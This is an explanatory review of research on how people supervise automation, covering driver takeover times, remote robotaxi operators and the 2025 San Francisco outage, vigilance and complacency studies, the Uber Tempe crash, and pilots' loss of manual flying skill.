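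Warning the driver earlier generally helps. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, found that earlier requests enabled safer responses. But Liang and colleagues conclude that the benefit eventually reverses, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer, so that someone holding a phone gets more time than someone watching the road. This is sensible for planned exits but can do little about a sudden obstacle, because the car cannot warn the driver before its sensors detect the obstacle.

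### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times under different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their overall mean was 2.72 seconds. Comparisons within individual studies show what made drivers faster or slower:

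| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long warning instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of staying alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for visual signals come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers given a longer warning tend to take over later because they use the time to check the mirrors and adjust their position. The slowest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A long takeover time may therefore mean that a careful driver saw no need to hurry.

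In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in ordinary motorway traffic, with no emergency to hurry them. The drivers, aged 20 to 52, travelled at 70 mph and either monitored the system or read. Requests came 30 to 45 seconds apart, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

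In Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), drivers who were monitoring took a median of 4.56 seconds to take over (range 1.97 to 25.75), and drivers who were reading took a median of 6.06 seconds (range 3.17 to 20.99). The slowest driver was in the monitoring group and probably could have responded sooner but chose not to. Eriksson also measured the time until the driver pressed a button on a central screen to switch modes, which is later than the first touch of the wheel or brake that most other studies used.

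These times therefore show how long drivers take to respond to a non-urgent request, not how long they need in an emergency. The non-urgent case matters because most requests will probably be for planned exits. Eriksson warned that designers who apply the short warnings used in some emergency studies, such as 7 seconds, to these routine requests may cause drivers to swerve or brake harshly when there was no danger.

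At the other extreme, the thesis reports that Google's professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads. These drivers were trained for the task and expected failures, unlike an owner who receives one request a month.

### Why the slowest drivers matter

The average takeover time is little help in judging whether a warning is long enough. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 takeovers last 2.5 seconds and the other ten last 12 seconds. The mean is 2.6 seconds, well under a 10-second warning, but ten drivers are late. An alarm that saved everyone half a second would reduce the mean to 2.1 seconds, but the same ten drivers would still be late.

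Real takeover times have this lopsided shape, with most drivers responding quickly and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and the spread, so a condition that slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, probably also makes the slowest takeovers slower. However, they caution that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe warning time.

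Designers of seats and controls commonly aim to suit 90 percent of the population, according to the thesis. A seat that doesn't fit makes a tall person uncomfortable, but a driver who gets too little warning to take over may crash. If the warning is long enough for 95 percent of takeovers, the car still reaches its limit with nobody in control after one request in 20.

Experiments probably make the tail look shorter than it is. Some participants never responded, and the reported averages omit them. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. De Winter and colleagues calculated that participants drove for an average of 51 minutes, including practice, which gave them little time to become drowsy. Many also took over several times, and practice made them faster. A bias in the other direction is that people know a simulator cannot hurt them, so they may react more slowly than they would on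 a road. Even if the averages were adjusted for these biases, they would not show how often a car's owner will be asleep after two hours on an empty motorway.

### What the machine must do when nobody responds

An unconscious driver cannot take over, however long the warning, so the machine needs a way to reach a safe state without help. For a car, this usually means stopping.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) shows how such a sequence can work. Participants lay in a simulator seat reclined to 45 degrees, and in some drives they were allowed to sleep. When the car needed the driver, it raised the backrest, displayed a red steering wheel and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. After 30 seconds, the car came to a standstill. Thirty seconds is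 generous, since a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 900 metres in that time. The car could give this much warning only for a limit that was known well in advance.

The safe stop also takes up part of the warning. Suppose that an obstacle lies 300 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, which gives a warning time of 10 seconds. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a fairly gentle rate, it needs 150 metres to stop. It can therefore continue at full speed for only 5 seconds before it has to start braking. In general,

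time before braking = warning time − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration).

At twice the braking rate, the car could wait 7.5 seconds, but it would stop more abruptly, and a following driver would have less time to react. In Eriksson and Stanton's trial, half of the takeovers by drivers who were reading took longer than 6.06 seconds, although nobody had asked them to hurry. A car that brakes gently would have begun to stop before many such drivers took over. It makes sense for the car to slow down as soon as it issues the request, because this gives the driver more time and makes the stop shorter.

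Sometimes the car should stop without asking the driver to take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two groups of researchers who found that drivers in certain situations could hardly ever stabilise the car after taking over. Both groups recommended an automatic stop instead of a takeover request.

A car can make a safe stop only if it is still able to after the original fault. The stop also has to be safe for everyone else, so a hard shoulder is better than a live lane. Once the car has stopped, someone has to come and move it or tell it how to continue.

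### One person supervising many machines

For a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, that someone is usually a remote worker who looks after many vehicles. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. They estimate it as

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before it can continue alone. If a delivery robot runs for nine minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While one robot works alone for nine minutes, the operator can spend a minute on each of the nine others, then return to the first when it next needs attention.

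This schedule leaves the operator no time to rest and works only if requests arrive at even intervals. In practice, two robots may need help in one minute and none in the next. Suppose the nine minutes and the one minute are averages, and the actual times vary randomly (following exponential distributions). In a standard queueing model, a robot in a group of ten then waits about two minutes, on average, before the operator attends to it. About 2.5 of the ten robots are idle at any moment, compared with one in the perfect schedule. With five robots per operator, the average wait falls to about half a minute. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and a workable number may be only half as large.

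The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in interaction time. An operator who switches to another robot must first find out where it is and what has gone wrong. If this adds 30 seconds to each request, the fan-out drops from ten to seven.

Adaptive automation can relieve some of the pressure on the operator. Cleland-Huang and colleagues work on Drone Response, a system in which people supervise several drones in an emergency, such as a search. They suggest that the software could change the type and frequency of its alerts when the operator's responses begin to slow. This would protect the operator from overload, but the software would filter out information when the operator is least able to check what is missing.

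How much a delay in human help matters depends on what the machine can do in the meantime. A delivery robot at the side of a pavement can wait for two minutes, but a car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover 3.6 kilometres in that time. A remote worker who is also looking after other vehicles therefore cannot replace a driver in an emergency. The vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself and then request help.

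The formula fails when robots request help simultaneously. If all ten robots ask at once, the last one waits nine minutes. The event that causes the requests may also shorten the neglect time. If the robots need help every two minutes instead of every nine, the fan-out falls to three, and a fleet of 100 needs 34 operators instead of ten.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power failure in San Francisco tested this on 20 December 2025. At its height it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

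Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every vehicle must stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may occasionally ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some responses took long enough to add to the congestion.

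Requests that add up to a small amount of work over a day can overwhelm the staff when they arrive together. If one crossing in 20 had prompted a request, for example, 7,000 crossings would have produced 350. At a minute each, these would take just under six hours, which one person could manage in a shift if the requests were spread evenly. If they all arrived within an hour, six people working without a pause would barely keep up. The one-in-20 share and the one-minute response are assumptions, but the pattern would be the same with other values.

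Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many vehicles at once. He said that it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars, and that the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. His diagnosis fits Waymo's own account of the backlog. But the software still matters, since a car that needs no confirmation at a dark signal doesn't add a request to the queue.

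Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. The same event can therefore increase cars' need for help and prevent them from getting it. Adding staff does not solve this problem, because a car that loses its connection cannot receive their answers.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some of the stopped robotaxis were then blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as a separate case. Even when stopping is safe for a single car, a hundred cars stopping together may be unsafe for a city, particularly if they block a fire engine's route.

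Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was updating the software to give its cars more information about regional power cuts. If the update reduces the number of requests, it will lengthen the neglect time when the staff most need it. The update does not determine how many cars should be on the road in a different emergency. A fleet operator could set that limit in advance by working out how many simultaneous requests its staff can answer within a tolerable time, and withdraw cars before requests exceed that number.

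In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake. A convincing test would have to make many cars request help at once while some lose their connection, because testing one car at a time would never produce a queue of requests.

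## What does supervising automation do to a person's attention?

Many people who supervise automation have to keep watching it, unlike the driver of the motorway car, who may watch a film. They include the driver of a Level 2 car, the safety driver in a self-driving test vehicle, the airline pilot in cruise and the operator in a nuclear control room. Each spends hours watching equipment that works properly and has to notice when it fails. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this well, and experimenters have since measured what goes wrong.

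Researchers distinguish four effects of supervising automation on attention. Accident reports and news stories often call all of them inattention or over-reliance, but the effects have different causes and are measured in different ways.

| Effect | What happens | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | The longer a person watches for rare signals, the fewer they detect | Signals detected and response time in successive periods |
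| Complacency | A person checks the automation less than its real reliability warrants | Automation failures detected, or how often the person looks at the instruments |
| Automation bias | A person relies on automated advice instead of weighing other evidence | Wrong advice followed, or problems missed because the aid gave no alert |
| Being out of the loop | A person no longer follows the system's state closely enough to step in well | Speed and accuracy of manual control after a failure, and answers to questions about the current state |

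Suppose a Level 2 car fails to brake for a stationary lorry. A driver whose vigilance has fallen after two dull hours is looking at the road but is slow to notice the lorry. A complacent driver is reading a text message. A driver with automation bias sees the lorry but assumes there is no danger because the collision warning has not sounded. A driver who is out of the loop brakes promptly, without knowing that a van is close behind. A rest break may restore vigilance but will not correct automation bias.

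### Watching for rare signals

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited comes from experiments in the 1940s by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Researchers have since found the same decline in detection, called the vigilance decrement, in tasks that involve automation, including driving trains, controlling industrial processes and detecting computer intrusions.

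Fewer detections do not always mean that the person perceives less. People who expect few signals may also become reluctant to report one. To tell the two apart, researchers record false alarms as well as hits and calculate a sensitivity score:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that an operator starts a shift by detecting 84 percent of faults, with false alarms on 16 percent of normal readings. Two hours later the figures are 69 percent and 7 percent. The operator now misses nearly twice as many faults, but *d′* is about 2.0 both times. This operator can still tell a fault from a normal reading and has merely become more cautious about reporting one. A lower *d′* would point to a loss of perception, which a request to report doubtful cases would not repair.

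### Complacency and a second task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a personal-computer flight simulation. In four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves. The software's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

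After about 20 minutes, participants using software with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its misses than those using software with varying reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Falling vigilance alone does not easily explain this result, because people who only had to watch should have suffered most from the monotony.

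In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment of the same design in more detail. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, monitored four gauges for malfunctions, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. The software caught 14 of the 16 (87.5 percent) at high reliability and nine (56.25 percent) at low reliability. A malfunction that nobody corrected disappeared after ten seconds.

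Detection in the varying group soon exceeded 80 percent, while in the constant group it remained low. When the experimenters shut the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up, although both groups had performed equally well by hand during training. The varying group's steering and fuel management were no worse, so it had not monitored better by neglecting those tasks.

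The constant group was complacent only if its members checked the software less than was warranted. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of those the software missed. At high reliability, that participant would glance 30 times in ten minutes to catch about one of the two missed malfunctions. The experimenters had also told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so glancing infrequently may have been a sensible way to follow instructions.

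Another result is better evidence of complacency. Within the constant group, people whose software missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes detected no larger a share of them than people whose software missed two. Someone who adjusted their checking to the software's record would check more often when it missed more. The participants seem to have formed an opinion of the software early and kept to it.

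Nobody would install an autopilot that missed one fault in eight, so the size of the laboratory effect does not apply directly to a cockpit. Parasuraman and his co-workers suspected that complacency would persist at reliabilities of 99 percent or more. That is plausible, because people would see even less reason to check, but neither experiment tested it. The results also suggest that making automation less reliable might keep people alert, but this would create more failures for them to catch.

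### Following wrong advice

Complacency is about how often a person checks the automation, while automation bias is about how much weight they give its output when making decisions. Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and errors of commission, in which the person follows its wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

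In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues observed errors of commission among airline pilots in a simulator. A false automated alert called for the pilots to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert, but would reduce its power to idle. Asking operators how they use an aid is therefore a poor substitute for giving them wrong advice in a simulator and watching what they do.

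Researchers offer several explanations for automation bias: people tend to choose the course that takes the least mental effort, to credit the aid with better analysis than their own, and to put in less effort when they share a task, as they do with human colleagues. Adding a second person may not help much. In a later experiment, automation bias was about as common in two-person crews as in pilots flying alone.

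The line between automation bias, where a person follows an automated aid's wrong advice, and complacency is blurry. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that both arise from overlapping processes of attention, since someone who accepts wrong advice may not have looked at the instruments that contradict it. Eye-tracking can show whether the operator looked. If they looked at the correct reading and still followed the aid, telling them to look more often will not help.

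### Stepping in after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when automation stops and a person has to continue alone. Students carried out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make recommendations. The students' share of the decisions ranged from all of them to none. The system then failed, and the students had to make the decisions themselves.

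In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, students who had left more to the system took longer to decide after it failed. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what would happen next. Intermediate arrangements, in which students still took part in the decisions, preserved more of their speed and awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people can follow a system's choice without working out the situation as they would have to if they were choosing themselves.

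A common way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what was happening. For the motorway car, the questions might cover how fast it is travelling and whether there is a vehicle in the next lane. This method can reveal that a person is out of the loop before any failure occurs, but it interrupts the task and cannot be used on a real road.

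Navigation was the students' only task, so they could become detached from it even with nothing else competing for their attention. Short periods of automation may do less harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three flight tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control, repeating this cycle for a total of four times. They found no lasting loss of performance after manual control resumed, but with only six people in each group, they could easily have missed a small one.

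### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose track of what they do not decide themselves, a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with software that helps surgeons find their position inside the body. More of this help should make surgeons faster and more accurate until the software makes a mistake.

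The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch led in 2014, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, she and her colleagues ranked the versions from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with the results. A rank correlation of +1 means that an outcome rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that it had no consistent trend.

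| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these point in the predicted direction, although the result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Individual experiments disagreed. For instance, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that situation awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation.

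The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation and supports the earlier advice to leave high-risk decisions to air traffic controllers. But the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure.

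Rank correlations also leave out the size of the gains and losses, which a designer needs to know. Suppose that a higher degree of automation saves an amount *b* each time it works and costs an extra *c* each time it fails, and that it fails on a share *p* of occasions. It pays off when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*.

If the automation fails once in 10,000 occasions, the higher degree of automation is the worse choice only when the extra harm from a failure, *c*, is more than 9,999 times the routine benefit. Saving a pilot a few seconds could easily be too small a benefit if a failure means a crash, while a large reduction in everyday collisions could be enough. The lumberjack effect is a reason to measure *c*, but it does not settle whether to automate.

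### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the predictions with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant and its control room. Crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what was predicted. Workload and performance during failures did not change measurably.

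The two researchers had been accumulating doubts for some time. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, review four studies from nuclear simulators:

- In a 1998 study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the equipment did, different formulas could justify almost any ranking.
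- In a French experiment in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on failure performance, workload or situation awareness. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, not licensed crews.
- In a second experiment in 2002, situation awareness rose with automation, though only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).
- In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers looked for episodes in which operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable ones. After experts had examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

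Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 paper. The most serious is that the automation never failed, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation breaks down or gives wrong advice. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the plant did not close, but the software supporting the crew kept working. Better support should help a crew deal with a broken valve, just as a working lane-keeping system may help a driver with a burst tyre.

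They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say which plant parameters were important at that moment, and a well-trained operator might know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure in 2018 on the grounds that its scores responded to changes in the scenario. That shows it measures something about the situation, but not necessarily knowledge of current values.

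They also objected that the experiment had too few crews to rule out an effect, that it did not measure routine performance, and that the analysis gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. Self-reports are weak evidence, as Mosier's pilots showed, whether they support the effect or count against it.

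In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning make a broader argument that does not depend on this experiment. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks cannot predict performance in a control room. Licensed operators work in crews, know the plant and have practised its failures, unlike students who learned a task that morning. The 2018 review lists six experiments from complex work settings. Five measured situation awareness, and none of those five found that it fell as automation increased. However, most of them found no significant difference, which can happen in small experiments even when an effect exists.

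In other nuclear research, by contrast, Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but also reduced their situation awareness.

The meta-analysis is still good evidence about novices doing simple tasks. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for experienced crews, so control-room designers cannot rely on either side's conclusion. A useful trial would have licensed crews use the automation until they are accustomed to it, then make the automation itself fail, and compare how well the crews recover at different degrees of automation.

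### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. A safety operator sat alone behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

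The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, the car was about 110 metres away, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 28 metres. But the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path.

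The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause needless emergency braking. The car therefore sounded an alert and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

The operator was there to catch errors like these. According to the NTSB, she had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. She braked only after the car hit Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

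The NTSB called the operator's behaviour automation complacency. The term fits because she checked the car far less than an experimental system required. By the time she looked up, she was also out of the loop and had about a second to understand the scene and act. The evidence does not suggest automation bias, because she was not weighing the car's advice against what she saw. No one can tell how vigilant she would have been without the phone.

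Uber's supervision made both the software's errors and the operator's distraction more dangerous. The company relied on the operator during the one-second delay but gave her no warning when it began. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Some months before the crash, Uber had also cut each test car's crew from two people to one. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced them to the company's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

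A second crew member might have objected to the operator using a phone, although the experiments with pilots suggest that two people can follow the same wrong advice. Reviewing the recordings would have cost less and could have exposed the habit before anyone died. Neither measure would have fixed the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, but fixing only the software would have left the operator still unsupervised when the next fault occurred.

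In Tempe, the software kept driving while misinterpreting what was in front of it, and it neither switched itself off nor reported a fault. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly, and they describe aviation events that were not simple losses of function. The same year, Kanaan and Donmez applied Skraaning and Jamieson's categories to research on automated driving. Only two of the 164 studies they reviewed had tested a systemic failure, such as automation operating outside the conditions it was designed for. Researchers therefore know much more about drivers who receive a takeover request than about drivers whose car keeps going when it should stop.

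## Which skills do people lose when a machine takes over the task?

An operator who is watching closely when the automation fails may still be unable to take over the task. Bainbridge expected this, because the operator no longer practises what the machine does every day. Researchers measure how much ability people lose by testing their unassisted performance, which is how well they do the task with the automation switched off.

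People may perform a task poorly without automation for several reasons. They may have once done it well but lost some of that ability through lack of practice, which is called skill decay. They may never have acquired the skill, perhaps because the automation was already on when they were learning. Or they may still have the skill but make less effort because they have grown used to help that is no longer there. A NASA presentation makes a similar distinction in airline accidents, between crews who were not monitoring, crews whose skills had deteriorated and crews who never had the skills they needed.

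Suppose someone has used the motorway car for a year and now merges badly when driving by hand. If they used to merge well and a few hours of practice restore the ability, the skill had decayed. If they learned to drive in such a car and have never merged in heavy traffic, they never had the skill and need to be taught it from the beginning. If they merge well with an examiner in the passenger seat, they still have the skill but weren't making the effort, and more practice wouldn't fix that. One test at the end of the year can't tell these drivers apart, so the tester also needs a record of how each of them drove before.

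### How fast unused skills fade

A forgetting curve plots how much of a skill remains against the time since the person last practised it. Reviewers had long thought that the curve is steep at first and then flattens out. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, hoped to draw it from 189 results in 53 articles. Typically, people learned a task, took a test, went without practice and took the test again. The measure of loss was

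*d* = (mean score at the later test − mean score after training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

A *d* of −1 means that the average person now scores no better than someone who ranked 16th from the bottom in a group of 100 straight after training. The main analysis used 178 of the results:

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
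| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

People generally lost more skill after longer gaps in practice, but the average loss does not rise steadily with time. People who had gone one to three months without practice had apparently lost less than people who had gone a week, probably because each row combines different people doing different tasks. Arthur and colleagues gave up on fitting a curve because their data were too unevenly distributed.

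Their best-known figure is a *d* of −1.4 after more than a year, although the detailed results give about −1.3 and come from only three data points. A *d* of −1.4 means that the average person scores below 92 percent of people who have just finished training. They instead describe it as performance at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, which mistakes a ranking for a proportion and makes the loss sound small.

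People lost more skill at mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (average *d* = −1.15), than at physical ones (−0.75). Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). People also did much worse when they were later tested in different conditions from those they had trained in, but only four results support that.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of skills with a physical component, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed fell by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

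These figures are a starting point for scheduling refresher training, but later losses remain uncertain. If accuracy kept falling in a straight line, the whole gain would be gone after 13 months. If people instead lost half of the remaining gain every 6.5 months, they would still have a quarter of it at that point.

Operators of automated systems also differ from the people in most of these experiments, who learned a new skill and then stopped using it altogether. An airline pilot has flown for years and still works every week, but the autopilot does most of the flying. Experiments with working pilots are therefore better evidence of how automation affects skills.

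### Flying by hand and keeping track of the flight

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) separated the hand-eye skill of flying from the thinking that goes with it. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging 17,844 flight hours, in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each pilot had a co-pilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

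The 16 pilots flew parts of a flight with different amounts of automation. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, and on 7 of 48 when they flew by hand without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. The difference was not statistically significant, although only two of the pilots said they ever practised with both aids off.

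When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with partial automation (the flight director and automatic throttle) and on 2 of 32 with none. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but largely intact.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer. All had trained in this, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon. The errors came afterwards, when they had to keep track of where they were and what to do next. Only one of the 16 pilots made no errors. Seven were miles off at the point for abandoning the landing, six flew the wrong heading after it, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

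The experimenters then switched off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced faults. When an altimeter gave a false reading, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The cockpit had other working altimeters, and all five pilots who did not check them strayed from their assigned altitude.

This contrast between manual and mental skills agrees with the analysis by Arthur and colleagues. It also fits a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but forgot procedures. However, Casner's team had no earlier test scores for its own pilots, only their recollections of training. Three of the 16 did not recall considerable training in puzzling instrument readings, so some of the weakness in fault-finding may not have been a loss of skill. Pilots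 who practised such faults in their airline's regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the practice covers only a few familiar failures.

Lapses of effort may also have contributed. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose it if they daydream. Wandering thoughts could also have directly caused the errors during the test. A retest under closer supervision would help separate the two explanations.

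### Fine control in short-haul and long-haul pilots

A larger experiment gives more reason to worry about manual flying skills. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. In the test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots had to follow two needles, one showing sideways drift from the ideal path and the other showing vertical drift.

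*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) compared short-haul pilots, who had made about 16 landings in the previous month, with long-haul pilots, who had made two or three. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or time since flight school. Long-haul captains averaged almost 15,000 flight hours, over four times as many as short-haul first officers, but this experience did not make up for having made so few recent landings.

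*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, gives an idea of the size of the loss. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. With groups this small, chance could produce such a gap (Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07). But the captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers', and chance is very unlikely to explain that difference.

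Age does not easily explain the difference between the fleets, because the 2016 experiment included captains and first officers from both. The type of aircraft might explain it, since the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is over four times heavier. The researchers reply that Airbus designs the two to handle alike and that both have to meet the same limits. This is a fair defence, but a stronger test would move long-haul pilots to short-haul flying for a few months and see whether their accuracy returned.

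Some of the difference may also reflect a choice. When following the sideways needle, pilots used a strategy of leaving small, steady errors uncorrected in 47 percent of the long-haul flight segments, compared with 35 percent of the short-haul ones. A pilot can do this to save effort and still be able to fly more precisely.

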